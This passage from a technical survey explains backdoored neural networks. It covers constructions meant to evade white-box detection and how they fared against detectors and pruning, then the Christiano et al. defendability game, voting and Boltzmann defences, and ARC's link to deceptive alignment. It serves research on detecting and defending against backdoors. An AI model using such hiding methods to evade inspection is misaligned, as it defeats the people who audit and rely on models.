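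Such obfuscation guarantees only that two obfuscated programs with the same behaviour look alike. An obfuscated network would still be easy to tell apart from an ordinary one. The honest models in this result must therefore contain obfuscated circuits too, which Bogdanov and colleagues criticise as contrived. The result applies to the bank only if the bank has agreed to accept an obfuscated network, perhaps because Snoogle wants to protect its trade secrets.

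Cryptographers can build this kind of obfuscation from well-founded assumptions, but the known methods are far too slow for practical networks. Kalavasis and colleagues did not demonstrate their backdoor on a real network.

Also in 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformer language models. No efficient adversary can trigger the backdoor without the secret, even with access to the weights. But Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that this is weaker than full white-box undetectability. As with the 2022 signature backdoor, a buyer may see that the backdoor is there without being able to trigger it.

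### Noise as a reference for trained classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 study standard image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues modify only the last, fully connected layers of a trained classifier. The distribution of trained weights is unknown, so as a substitute they add Gaussian noise to some of the weights and treat the noisy network as the clean reference. The noise is weak enough that it should not change the predictions. The backdoored network has the same kind of noise, plus extra variance along secret sparse directions that carry a signal from the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

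Subtracting the original weights and rescaling turns the task of telling the two networks apart into exactly the sparse PCA problem behind the 2022 ReLU construction, so an efficient detector would solve sparse PCA. The proof covers networks with any fixed number of layers, even when the detector knows the original weights. It shows that every efficient detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider. It can't show that the advantage is negligible, because known algorithms for sparse PCA are too fast for that.

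Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce the reference distribution. Choudhary and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to. The noisy network makes the same predictions as the original, so any sound detector has to classify it as clean, and a detector that does so must also classify the backdoored version as clean. In their tests, the noisy networks agreed with the originals on 97.2% to almost 100% of images.

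The argument works for a detector that judges networks by their behaviour. Choudhary and colleagues proved that the added noise hides the backdoor, but they did not prove that the noise itself is hidden. A bank that could recognise the noise could therefore refuse every model containing it, whether or not the model also had a backdoor.

The attack was tested on three network designs and three image collections. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the design. On traffic signs in 43 classes, it worked on 61% to 75%, with large differences between runs. Three existing detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger had a mean advantage of only 0.12.

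Measuring accuracy would have worked better in some cases. On CIFAR-10, the noisy reference version of ResNet-18, a common image network, averaged 86.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points over ten runs. The backdoored version averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Flagging every network below 85% would catch most of the backdoored ones and almost none of the references.

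The theorem rules out such a test when the layers are wide enough, so these networks were evidently too small, or the changes to them too large, for it to apply. The test requires a rough idea of how accurate the honest network would have been, which a buyer may not have. It would also be much weaker against the Vision Transformer, a newer design that lost only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.

Fine-tuning for 20 passes over 1% of the training data reduced the trigger's success rate on ResNet-18 with traffic signs from 60.8% to 21.9%. But on CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked at least 99% of the time in two of the three designs.

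### A direction that the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues train a classifier with one extra layer before the output, then increase the variance of that layer's weights along a chosen direction. They then merge the extra layer into the output layer, which restores the original architecture. The method uses no artificial noise. The chosen direction leads from one class to another in the network's internal representation, for example from ships to trucks. Any network that can tell ships from trucks must have learned some such direction.

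The proof no longer applies with this choice, because it relies on sparse PCA being hard when the secret direction is random, and a tester could estimate the direction between two classes. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of full white-box undetectability. They conjecture that, with suitable settings, no practical test can distinguish the added variance from the irregularities that training leaves in any network. The conjecture applies only to buyers who can't train comparable clean models themselves. They also give no well-defined range for the size of the change, though they expect smaller changes to be harder to detect.

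The experiments covered 16 combinations of network, image collection and class pair, using photographs and medical images. The trigger moved 85% to 100% of images into the target class. Neural Cleanse, a detector that looks for a class reachable by an unusually small change, identified the target class in fewer than half of the runs for every combination.

Eggen and colleagues also tried to disable the backdoor by pruning inactive weights, clipping large ones or adding random noise. They stopped each treatment before it reduced the network's accuracy by more than 5%, and concluded that none of their defences neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

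That conclusion is too strong, because the trigger often fools a clean network as well. A defence can't be expected to push the success rate below that level. Five of the 16 combinations show how much this matters:

| Network and change of class | Trigger on clean network | Trigger on backdoored network | After the most effective of the three treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 73% (clipping) |
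| ResNet-18, erythroblast to basophil (blood cells) | 49% | 90% | 54% (clipping) |
| ResNet-18, lymphocytes to debris (tissue) | 27% | 88% | 35% (clipping) |
| Vision Transformer, lymphocyte to monocyte (blood cells) | 25% | 98% | 44% (pruning) |
| Vision Transformer, car to truck (photographs) | 91% | 95% | 93% (noise) |

In the tissue example, clipping removed 53 of the 61 percentage points the backdoor had added. In the car example, the backdoor had added only four points, so the high success rate after treatment mostly reflects an ordinary adversarial example. The backdoor survived best in cases like the first row, where it added many points and clipping removed less than a third of them.

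### Whether the 2026 lattice results matter

Not all of these constructions depend on lattices. The proof by Choudhary and colleagues relies on the planted clique problem, and Eggen and colleagues rely on their own conjecture. Bogdanov and colleagues use a lattice assumption, but only to show that outsiders can't find strong collisions. A fast algorithm for general lattice problems would remove the evidence that the key is valuable, but the backdoored network would remain just as close to an honest one, because that part of the proof doesn't assume any problem is hard to compute.

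The quantum algorithm that an Anthropic model found in November 2026 applies to module lattices, which are made of blocks with a special algebraic structure. For a fixed number of blocks of size n, CIRG give the running time as n^(O(log n)), ignoring smaller factors. This is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that designers use structured lattices because they make cryptography more efficient, and that the most practical attacks had essentially ignored the structure. The new algorithm exploits it, but gains an advantage only when the blocks are extremely large. The standards use blocks of size 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG estimate that attacking even the smallest versions of the two current standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum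 operations.

Neither CIRG nor Ryan discusses backdoors, so their relevance to backdoors is an inference. Like CLWE, the assumption that Bogdanov and colleagues use is unaffected because it rests on the worst-case hardness of general lattice problems. CIRG also mention attacks that need no quantum computer and take slightly less than exponential time, but those also target structured lattices.

*A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, August 2026) describes an algorithm that, combined with known reductions, would solve Learning With Errors and find approximately shortest vectors in general lattices. The claim is disputed. If the algorithm worked, the evidence that Bogdanov and colleagues' key is valuable would no longer apply to an outsider with a large quantum computer. The 2022 random Fourier feature backdoor would be affected more, because its undetectability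 also depends on lattice problems being hard.

Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry answered with a no-go theorem against Simon's approach. They know of no repair that meaningfully gets around it, though they do not claim that none exists. Simon posted a revised version in October 2026, and the three have not withdrawn their result. Even a correct version of Simon's algorithm would need a quantum computer, so it would not make these problems easier for a buyer without one.

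## The defendability game and its statistical threshold

The constructions so far hide a backdoor from a buyer who inspects the model before using it. Christiano and colleagues studied a buyer who also has a particular input to judge. They modeled this as a game between an attacker and a defender and worked out, up to a constant factor, how much a defender with unlimited computing time can lose. The answer depends only on the VC dimension of the class of possible models and on the fraction of inputs the attacker may change.

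### The moves

Every model in the game is a function that maps strings of n bits to 0 or 1, and every function comes from a fixed class F. The attacker knows the defender's strategy. If a neutral referee makes the random draws, the game has five moves:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. The referee draws a trigger x\* from D and shows it to the attacker.
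3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\*, also from F.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input x from D. On tails, the defender receives f\* and x\*.
5. The defender answers "accept" or "reject".

The defender receives a function f′ and an input x′ but doesn't see the coin. They have a full description of f′ and can request as many random inputs from D as they like, each with f′'s output. They also know ε, the limit on how much the attacker may change.

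The backdoored function is ε-valid if it meets two conditions:

Pr[f\*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*).

The defender wins by accepting on heads or rejecting on tails, and wins automatically if f\* is not ε-valid. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so a confidence of ½ is always achievable.

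In the loan example, D describes the applications the bank receives and f is the classifier an honest supplier would have delivered. The trigger x\* is the application of a customer who pays Snoogle for approval. Snoogle does not choose this customer, but it can tailor the backdoor to their application.

Since f\* must also come from F, the class has to be rich enough to contain backdoored models. Suppose F contained only cut-offs on income. To change the answer for one applicant, the attacker would have to move the cut-off past that applicant, which changes the answer for everyone in between. This stays within the limit only if the applicant is among the fraction ε just above the cut-off or the fraction ε just below it. No valid backdoor exists for any other trigger, so a defender who accepts everything wins with probability at least 1 − ε.

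The game becomes interesting for the bank if F also contains classifiers that apply a cut-off but approve one extra application below it, like the one that approved an applicant with an income of 12,000. Adding these classifiers raises the VC dimension of F from 1 to 2.

### The timing of the trigger

The attacker learns the trigger after choosing f but before choosing f\*. Moving it either way would spoil the game.

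If the attacker had to choose f\* first, a random trigger would be one of the changed inputs with probability at most ε. A defender who accepted everything would then lose at most a fraction ε/2 of games.

If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, the defender might only be able to guess. Christiano and colleagues show this with the functions that output 1 on exactly one n-bit string, and with D uniform. The attacker chooses f to output 1 only on x\*, then picks another string y at random and chooses f\* to output 1 only on y. The two functions differ only on x\* and y, two of the 2ⁿ strings.

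On heads, the defender receives a function that outputs 1 on some random string, together with an unrelated random input. On tails, they receive the same kind of pair, because y is unrelated to x\*. (A small adjustment covers the case where y and x\* are equal.) So no strategy can do better than a coin toss, even though the VC dimension is only 1.

In this example, the attacker effectively removes a backdoor. The original function has an odd exception at x\*, and f\* gives the usual answer there, so neither the input nor the answer looks unusual to the defender.

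An attacker who could choose the trigger would not need to see it early. They could let f output 1 on a random string a, name a as the trigger, and let f\* output 1 somewhere else. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, describes a more general strategy in which the attacker finds two functions that agree on most inputs and uses an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Nothing would then distinguish the original function from the backdoored one.

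Under the actual rules, the attacker commits to a function f that outputs 1 only on some string a, and the trigger x\* is almost certainly a different string. The attacker must then deliver the only function in the class that outputs 1 on x\*. The defender can reject whenever f′(x′) = 1, and loses only if the random input is a, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

### The threshold

Write d for the VC dimension of F. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a defender can guarantee is

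max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity that lies between two fixed multiples of dε once d is large. Their proof gives the multiples. Apart from the floor of ½, the best confidence is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. For a sequence of ever richer classes, the confidence tends to 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

Suppose the class contains only cut-offs with at most one extra approval, so d = 2, and the backdoor may change the decision on at most one in a million of the applications the bank receives. By the theorem, the bank can then win with probability at least 0.99997. But if the classifier could be any function of 100 bits, d is 2¹⁰⁰. Under a uniform distribution, a backdoor that changes the decision on a single application has ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so dε = 1 and the bank can do no better than guess.

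### How the attacker limits the defender

The attacker puts all of D on a set of d inputs that F can label in every possible way, and fixes in advance one function from F for each pattern of labels. They choose one input s as a safe point, give each of the other d − 1 inputs probability ε, and give the rest of the probability to s. (If ε is so large that this would exceed 1, they share the probability equally among the d − 1 inputs.)

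To choose f, the attacker labels s with 0 and tosses a coin for the label of every other input. If the trigger is s, the attacker gives up and delivers f unchanged. Otherwise, they deliver the function that agrees with f everywhere on the set except at x\*. The backdoor is valid because this changes the label of only one input, which has probability at most ε.

Flipping one label in a random pattern of labels leaves the pattern looking random. So when x′ is not s, the defender sees a random pattern and a random input whichever way the referee's coin fell, and can only guess. Inputs other than s come up with probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender loses half of those games, so they win with probability at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. With d = 3 and ε = 0.1, for example, the defender has to guess in 20% of games and can win at most 90%.

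The attacker must name one function f, whereas f is random in this argument. But if a strategy loses 10% of games on average over the possible choices of f, it loses at least 10% for some particular f. The attacker knows the strategy and can choose that f.

Each backdoored function here is also one that the attacker might have chosen as the original, so the model contains no evidence of tampering. More computing power or closer study of the weights would therefore not help the defender.

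### Learning from small samples and voting

The defender tries to predict f(x′) and rejects if f′(x′) differs from the prediction. The defender doesn't have f, but f′ is nearly the same function, so its outputs on random inputs are nearly all correct labels for learning f.

Christiano and colleagues adapted their strategy from a defence against poisoned training data in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). Both the strategy and the defence use a learner from *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* (Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, 1994). The learner receives m random inputs, of which m − 1 are labelled, and predicts the missing label. Its prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m, for any input distribution and any labelling function in F.

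The learner pools all m inputs and lists every pattern of labels that F allows on them. The known labels leave only one or two of these patterns. If one is left, the learner uses it. If two are left, they differ only in the missing label, and the learner chooses between them by a rule it fixed before seeing any labels. Haussler and colleagues showed how to set this rule so that the learner rejects any given pattern in at most d of the pairs it belongs to. All m inputs are random draws, so the unlabeled one is equally likely to be any of them, and the learner mislabels it with probability at most d/m.

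For income cut-offs, the earlier rule of taking the lowest approved income in the sample is enough. Its prediction is wrong only if, of the m applicants, the new one is the poorest who qualifies, which has probability at most 1/m. *The one-inclusion graph algorithm is near-optimal for the prediction model of learning* (Li, Long and Srinivasan) proved that no algorithm can have a general bound substantially better than d/m.

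The defender uses this learner as follows:

1. Set m to the smallest whole number above 1/(5ε).
2. Draw a batch of m − 1 random inputs, label them with f′, and have the learner predict the answer on x′.
3. Repeat with fresh batches to obtain r predictions.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′), and accept otherwise.

If f′ is the original function, each prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m, so the average share of wrong predictions is at most d/m. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, more than half of the predictions are wrong with probability at most 2d/m, which bounds the chance of a false alarm.

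If f′ is backdoored, a prediction can be wrong because the batch contains an input on which f and f\* differ, or because the learner gets f(x\*) wrong even with labels from f itself. The defender loses only if at least half of the predictions are wrong, which requires at least one of these faults to affect at least a quarter of all predictions.

Markov's inequality gives a probability of at most 4d/m for the learner's own mistakes. Each of a batch's m − 1 inputs falls where f and f\* differ with probability at most ε, so the batch is contaminated with probability at most (m − 1)ε, which is no more than 1/5. Because batches are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of contaminated batches is likely to stray from its expected value. The probability that a quarter or more are contaminated is at most exp(−r/200), which the defender can make as small as they like by taking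 more votes.

A false alarm has probability at most 2d/m and a missed trigger at most 4d/m, plus the small exponential term. The referee's coin makes the two cases equally likely, so the defender loses with probability at most about 3d/m. Since m is greater than 1/(5ε), this is less than 15dε.

Larger batches would make the learner more accurate but also expose it to the backdoor. With ε = 0.00001, a batch of 20,000 inputs is contaminated at most 20% of the time. A batch of 200,000 could be contaminated 86% of the time, and most of the votes might then reproduce the backdoor.

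Voting lets the defender tolerate a 20% contamination rate. A defender who relied on one batch would need a smaller batch, chosen to balance an error of d/m against a contamination risk of mε. At the best batch size, this defender loses with probability about √(2dε). With d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, that is 4.5%, compared with 1.5% for voting. When ε is a thousand times smaller, the probabilities are 0.14% without voting and 0.0015% with it.

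However, adding votes does not correct the learner's own mistakes. If the learner tends to get an input wrong, most of the votes on it will be wrong. The theorem limits how many such inputs there are, and the attacker cannot pick one because the trigger is random.

The guarantee therefore applies only when the trigger resembles an ordinary random input. In the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed in 2022, the customer adds a signature or a secret vector to the application. The altered application is not a random draw from those the bank receives, so a learner trained on ordinary applications could be wrong about it.

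The rules give the defender the model's full description, but this strategy only needs the model's outputs. A bank with black-box access could use it if it knew the class F and had enough genuine applications to submit.

The learner takes exponential time in general. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk about the paper, Hilton (2024) concedes that unlimited computation is an unrealistic assumption, but argues that faster methods can sometimes approximate a slow algorithm. ARC's example is using ordinary neural-network training in place of an optimal learner.

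### The bounds in numbers

The two bounds differ by a factor of about 30 in the defender's chance of losing. The table lists their values for several combinations of d and ε.

| VC dimension d | ε | Inputs per vote | Confidence the defender can guarantee | Highest confidence the attacker allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001 | 20,000 | 0.985 | 0.9995 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.995 |
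| 100 | 0.001 | none (guessing) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.01 | none (guessing) | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.85 | 0.995 |

In the first row, m is 20,001. With 2,000 votes, exp(−r/200) is about 0.00005, which is negligible, and the defender needs 40 million inputs in total. In the fourth row, the defender is close to chance whatever they do. The third row lies in the range the proof doesn't settle, where the best confidence could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95.

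A confidence of 0.985 in the game could still mean many false alarms at a bank. Half of the game's inputs are triggers, while a bank might receive one trigger in a million applications. The proof allows false alarms on up to 1% of ordinary applications, so a bank that handles 10,000 applications a day might flag 100 honest ones daily. It might also miss up to 2% of triggers.

The bank would also have to guess ε, which is given in the game. If its guess were too small, its batches would be too large and the backdoor could contaminate most of them. A guess that was too large would leave the learner with too few examples.

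The last row of the table is meant to represent a large neural network. ARC describes the VC dimension of a neural network as similar to its number of parameters, so d would be about a billion for a model with a billion parameters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) relies only on the VC dimension being polynomial in the number of parameters, which allows a much larger value.

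Even with d at a billion, a guarantee of 0.85 requires the backdoor to change no more than one input in 100 billion. Each vote then needs a new model trained on 20 billion inputs. The original model labels those inputs, so nobody has to label them by hand, but a bank will never see that many loan applications.

These figures may be too pessimistic. ARC calls the VC bound for neural networks notoriously weak and points out that a defence based on learning does better whenever learning works better than the bound predicts. The proof uses d only to bound the learner's error rate, so the defender can substitute the actual error rate q, which bounds the chance of losing at about 3q. If a network trained on 20,000 of the model's answers would match the original function on 99.9% of inputs, the defender could win 99.7% of games against a backdoor with ε = 0.00001. If it would match on only 80%,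 the bound would guarantee nothing better than guessing.

### The same vote against poisoned data

Hanneke and colleagues studied an attacker who tampers with the training data instead of the finished model. The attacker knows which input the learner will have to classify and may replace up to a fraction η of the training examples to make the learner misclassify it. The learner knows η but not the input.

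The learner splits its data into about 7ηn batches, where n is the number of examples, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. Suppose there are 10 million examples and the attacker can replace 100 of them, so that η is 0.00001. The learner makes 700 batches of about 14,300 examples. The attacker can spoil at most 100 batches, so at least 600 are certain to stay clean, whereas in the backdoor game it depends on chance whether most batches are clean.

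Hanneke and colleagues proved that this method has an error rate of at most 42dη when some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly. They also proved that, for any class with at least three functions, there is a distribution on which every learner has an error rate of at least the smaller of dη/32 and 1%. With d = 100 and η = 0.00001, the upper bound is 4.2% and the lower bound is about 0.003%. They did not try to optimise the constants, and they list narrowing the gap as an open problem.

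Their lower bound also uses a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Each of these inputs except one is rare enough that, at least half the time, it appears at most ηn times in the training data. The attacker can then replace every example that reveals the input's label, so the learner has to guess the label.

The vote also provides a certificate for each prediction. If 500 of the 700 models vote to approve an application and 200 vote to refuse it, the attacker would have to change at least 150 votes to overturn the result. Each altered example affects only one batch, so fewer than 150 altered examples could not have changed the decision.

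Christiano and colleagues could not apply this result directly, because their attacker alters the function and is not limited to replacing a fixed number of examples. In their game, the defender can draw new batches indefinitely, but the backdoor may contaminate any of them.

Real data rarely fit any function in a class perfectly. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that without the assumption of a perfect fit, the unavoidable extra error, compared with the best function in the class, rises from about dη to about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. In the example above, it rises from 0.001 to roughly 0.03, ignoring constant factors. To achieve this rate, the learner must make random choices, because an attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 1.

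The backdoor game avoids this problem because f always belongs to F and the defender learns from a model's answers instead of noisy records. A bank that trained its copies from a simpler class than the supplier's would lose that protection.

Chornomaz and colleagues use a learner that picks a function at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the function's error on the training data rises. They use it because it is stable, meaning that changing a few examples changes these probabilities only slightly. The attacker therefore has little influence on the result. Christiano and colleagues had already used a similar idea against backdoors.

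### Averaging over nearby functions

Their alternative to voting is the Boltzmann strategy, after the distribution in physics under which a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy. Here, distance from the suspect function takes the place of energy. The defender draws a function h from F with probability

Q(h) ∝ P(h) · exp(−m|h − f′|).

The distance |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs, under D, on which h and f′ disagree. P is a set of starting weights, which the defender chooses, and m controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. The defender accepts if h(x′) = f′(x′) and rejects otherwise.

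With m = 50,000, a function that disagrees with f′ on one input in 50,000 keeps 37% of its starting weight, while one that disagrees on one in 5,000 keeps about 0.005%. The number m acts much like a sample size, because a function at distance t from f′ agrees with it on m random inputs with probability about exp(−mt).

The drawn function has to be close enough to f′ to resemble f, but the distribution has to be wide enough that it barely matters whether the centre is f or f\*. Moving the centre between them changes every distance by at most ε, and so every weight by a factor of at most exp(mε). The total weight can change by at most the same factor, so the probability of drawing any given function grows by a factor of at most exp(2mε). With m = 50,000 and ε = 0.00001, this factor is about 2.7. If functions drawn around f were wrong about the trigger 1% of the time, functions drawn around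 f\* would be wrong at most about 2.7% of the time.

The random trigger matters here too. Since the referee draws x\* from D, the chance that a function drawn around f is wrong about it equals the average distance between that function and f. With suitable starting weights, this distance is at most of order (d/m) log(m/d). Taking m = 1/ε gives a confidence of

1 − O(dε log(1/(dε))),

where O(…) means at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets.

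The logarithm appears because the bound contains the log of the number of ways a class can label m inputs, which is at most about (em/d)^d for a class with VC dimension d, where e is 2.718. Christiano and colleagues explain that the Boltzmann distribution never fully updates, much like a learner that assumes a constant share of its labels are wrong. They also found classes for which the average distance is that large, so a more careful version of the same argument could not remove the logarithm.

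One suitable choice of starting weights makes the labels of m random inputs as unpredictable as the class allows. With d = 100, ε = 0.00001 and m = 50,000, the proof's constants then give a confidence of about 0.96, compared with 0.985 for voting.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless consider the Boltzmann strategy more promising for catching real backdoors. It needs only one draw, whereas voting requires training many new models. An approximate draw could also start from the suspect model instead of from scratch, for example by adding small random changes to its weights.

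Another reason they give concerns backdoors that don't fit the game. The draw is not very sensitive to small changes in f, so it depends less on which function is treated as the original. They hope it could therefore detect strange behaviour already present in f, or anomalies that nobody would describe as small random modifications of a clean model.

With the Boltzmann strategy, the defender can also measure how often the functions they draw disagree with f′ on ordinary inputs. If these disagreements are rare and mε is small, the functions are also close to f, and the guarantee holds however large d is. For a network with a billion parameters, this check could be far more useful than a bound based on the VC dimension.

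The lower-compute version is untested, and its setting differs from the theorem's. The theorem is about functions that behave like f′, with starting weights chosen to cover the class broadly, whereas small random changes to the weights produce only networks closely related to f′. If the backdoor survives those changes, all of these networks will agree with f′ on the trigger, and the defender will accept it.

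## Defence in polynomial time: learning, decision trees and obfuscation

The learner inside the voting defence can take exponential time, which is too slow for a bank that has to answer applicants by the end of the day. Christiano and colleagues therefore also asked which classes a polynomial-time defender can protect.

They call a class F efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), a strategy that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ wins the game with probability at least 1 − δ.

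The definition restricts ε because the statistical theorem shows that even a defender with unlimited time would otherwise fail. The defender may require a smaller ε to reach higher confidence, but only polynomially smaller.

The time limit doesn't depend on ε, so the defender has no more time to catch a backdoor that affects one input in 2¹⁰⁰ than one that affects one in a million.

### Learning is enough

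If a class is efficiently PAC learnable, it is also efficiently defendable. The defender keeps the vote but replaces the slow learner with the fast one. They set both the learner's error rate and its failure probability to at most δ/12, so each prediction on a random input is wrong with probability at most δ/6. By the same calculation as before, the learner's mistakes add at most δ/2 to the defender's loss. Slightly more than 200 log(1/δ) votes keep the loss from contaminated batches below another δ/2.

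For δ = 0.05, that means 600 votes. If the learner needs m examples and ε is at most 1/(5m), at most a fifth of the batches will be contaminated. Since m is polynomial in n and 1/δ, this limit on ε is the inverse polynomial that the definition allows.

Suppose the bank's class again consists of income cut-offs with at most one extra approval. Each vote then needs 239 labelled applications, which makes about 143,000 across all votes, and the bank can tolerate a backdoor that changes up to 0.08% of decisions.

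### A class that is easy to defend and hard to learn

The converse fails if programs can query a random oracle, an idealised device that returns a fair random bit for each string of bits and always returns the same bit for the same string. Christiano and colleagues use it to define a class of 2ⁿ functions, each with its own n-bit key K. The function with key K maps x to the oracle's output on K followed by x.

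No efficient learner can learn these functions, because the labels it has seen don't help it predict the next one unless it queries the oracle with the right key. With n = 100, a learner that tried 1.5¹⁰⁰ keys would cover only about 3 in 10 trillion of the possible keys.

The published proof uses a counting argument instead. A learner that runs for 1.5ⁿ steps has fewer than 2^(1.5ⁿ) possible outputs, and the chance that a random function agrees with a given one on three quarters of inputs is at most exp(−2ⁿ⁻³). This argument covers only outputs that are fixed functions. A learner could also output a program that queries the oracle, and ruling that out requires the argument about keys.

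Defending the class is trivial under a uniform input distribution. The outputs of any two of its functions are random and independent, so the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, far more than ε allows. The attacker therefore has no valid move, and a defender who always accepts wins.

The attacker also chooses D and could concentrate it on inputs where f agrees with another function in the class, but the trigger is drawn at random from D. To beat this defender more than 5% of the time, the attacker would need a suitable replacement for f for more than 10% of possible triggers. Christiano and colleagues argue that random tables almost never provide replacements for that many triggers once ε is small enough compared with δ.

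This example is unsatisfying because the defender never has to detect anything. In a second version, valid backdoors exist and the defender still detects them. Each function now has one exception and is described by a key K, a special input z and a bit y. It outputs y on z and the value determined by K on every other input. Under a uniform distribution, the attacker can plant a backdoor for any trigger by making that trigger the exception and flipping its output. The new function differs from the original on at most two inputs, the old exception and the new one.

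The defender reads the description and rejects if x′ is the exception. Under a uniform distribution, this causes a false alarm with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A valid trigger has probability at most ε, so if D makes the honest exception common, the defender can first check whether x′ appears in a modest random sample. The functions are as hard to learn as before.

The same argument works without an oracle if we use a fixed table of random bits, but for n = 100 the table would have 2²⁰⁰ entries. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table. A pseudorandom function is an efficient program with a secret key, and its outputs look random to any efficient tester without the key. Their Conjecture 5.4 states that if one-way functions exist, some class of efficiently computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable.

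The difficulty is that two keys of a pseudorandom function can give nearly identical functions. For example, we can add a random input z to the key of any pseudorandom function and flip the function's output on z. An efficient tester will almost never query z, so the result is still pseudorandom. But two keys that differ only in z give functions that differ on only two inputs, and an attacker can choose such a pair. Christiano and colleagues thought the conjecture might not be too hard to prove, but no proof or refutation seems to have appeared by December 2026.

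### Checking the depth of a leaf

Decision trees are a more natural class in which defence is faster than learning. To evaluate a tree, one checks a single input bit at each branching point, moves left for 0 and right for 1, and reads the answer from the leaf. The size of a tree is its number of leaves. Christiano and colleagues found a defence for trees of polynomial size that works when D is uniform, meaning that each input bit is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability.

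The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits on the path to it. A random input reaches a given leaf of depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The defender evaluates f′ once, on x′, and rejects if

2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s,

where s is the largest size the class allows. This rule wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε < δ²/s².

For trees with at most s = 100 leaves and δ = 0.05, δ/s is 0.0005. Since 2⁻¹⁰ is about 0.00098 and 2⁻¹¹ is about 0.00049, the defender rejects at depth 11 or more. The limit on ε is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one input in four million.

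A false alarm happens when the defender receives the original tree and the random input lands in a leaf of depth 11 or more. Each such leaf receives at most 1 in 2,048 inputs, and the tree has at most 100 leaves, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 100/2,048, or about 4.9%.

For a missed trigger, let k be the depth of its leaf in f and k\* the depth of its leaf in f\*. The two paths together check at most k + k\* different bits. Any input that matches the trigger on those bits ends at the same two leaves, so f and f\* disagree on it too. Such inputs make up at least 2^(−(k + k\*)) of all inputs, and a valid backdoor can change at most a fraction ε. Because 2⁻²¹ (about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷) is greater than ε and 2⁻²² (about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷) is not, k + k\* must be at least 22.

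The attacker fixes f before the referee draws the trigger, so the trigger is a random input to f. With probability at least 95.1%, the trigger reaches a leaf of depth 10 or less in f. In that case, its leaf in f\* must have depth 12 or more, and the defender rejects. The defender therefore misses at most 4.9% of triggers.

For example, suppose f outputs 1 only when the first four bits are all 1, and the trigger is such an input. The attacker can make f\* check 18 other bits first. If all 18 match the trigger, f\* outputs 0, and at the first mismatch it evaluates f instead. This tree has 91 leaves and differs from f on 2⁻²² of inputs, just within the limit. The trigger's leaf has depth 4 in f and depth 18 in f\*, so the defender rejects.

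The defence takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and uses no random examples, whereas the voting defence would have to learn hundreds of new trees. But it requires a smaller ε. With 1,000-bit inputs, there are fewer than 2¹³⁰⁰ trees with at most 100 leaves, so the VC dimension is below 1,300. Voting with unlimited time would then guarantee 95% for ε up to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the limit for the depth rule.

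A polynomial-time defender could also protect decision trees by learning. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes a polynomial-time algorithm that learns trees under the uniform distribution using membership queries, in which the learner chooses inputs and asks for their labels. A defender who has the tree can answer these queries without help. It is unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm could learn trees from random examples alone.

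The depth rule can fail when the bits are not independent. Suppose each input is a row of 10,000 identical bits with one random bit flipped, and f outputs bit 1. If the trigger has bit 7 flipped, the attacker delivers a tree that outputs bit 7. The two trees give different outputs only when the flipped bit is bit 1 or bit 7, which is the case for 0.02% of inputs. The same attack works for every trigger except those with bit 1 flipped.

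With δ = 0.05, the theorem's limit for trees with two leaves is 0.0625%, so this backdoor would be small enough for the theorem to apply if the inputs were uniform. But each tree checks only one bit, so the depth rule always accepts. The example defeats only the depth rule, because a defender who rejected whenever the tree read the flipped bit would catch the backdoor.

### Looking at how the model reached its answer

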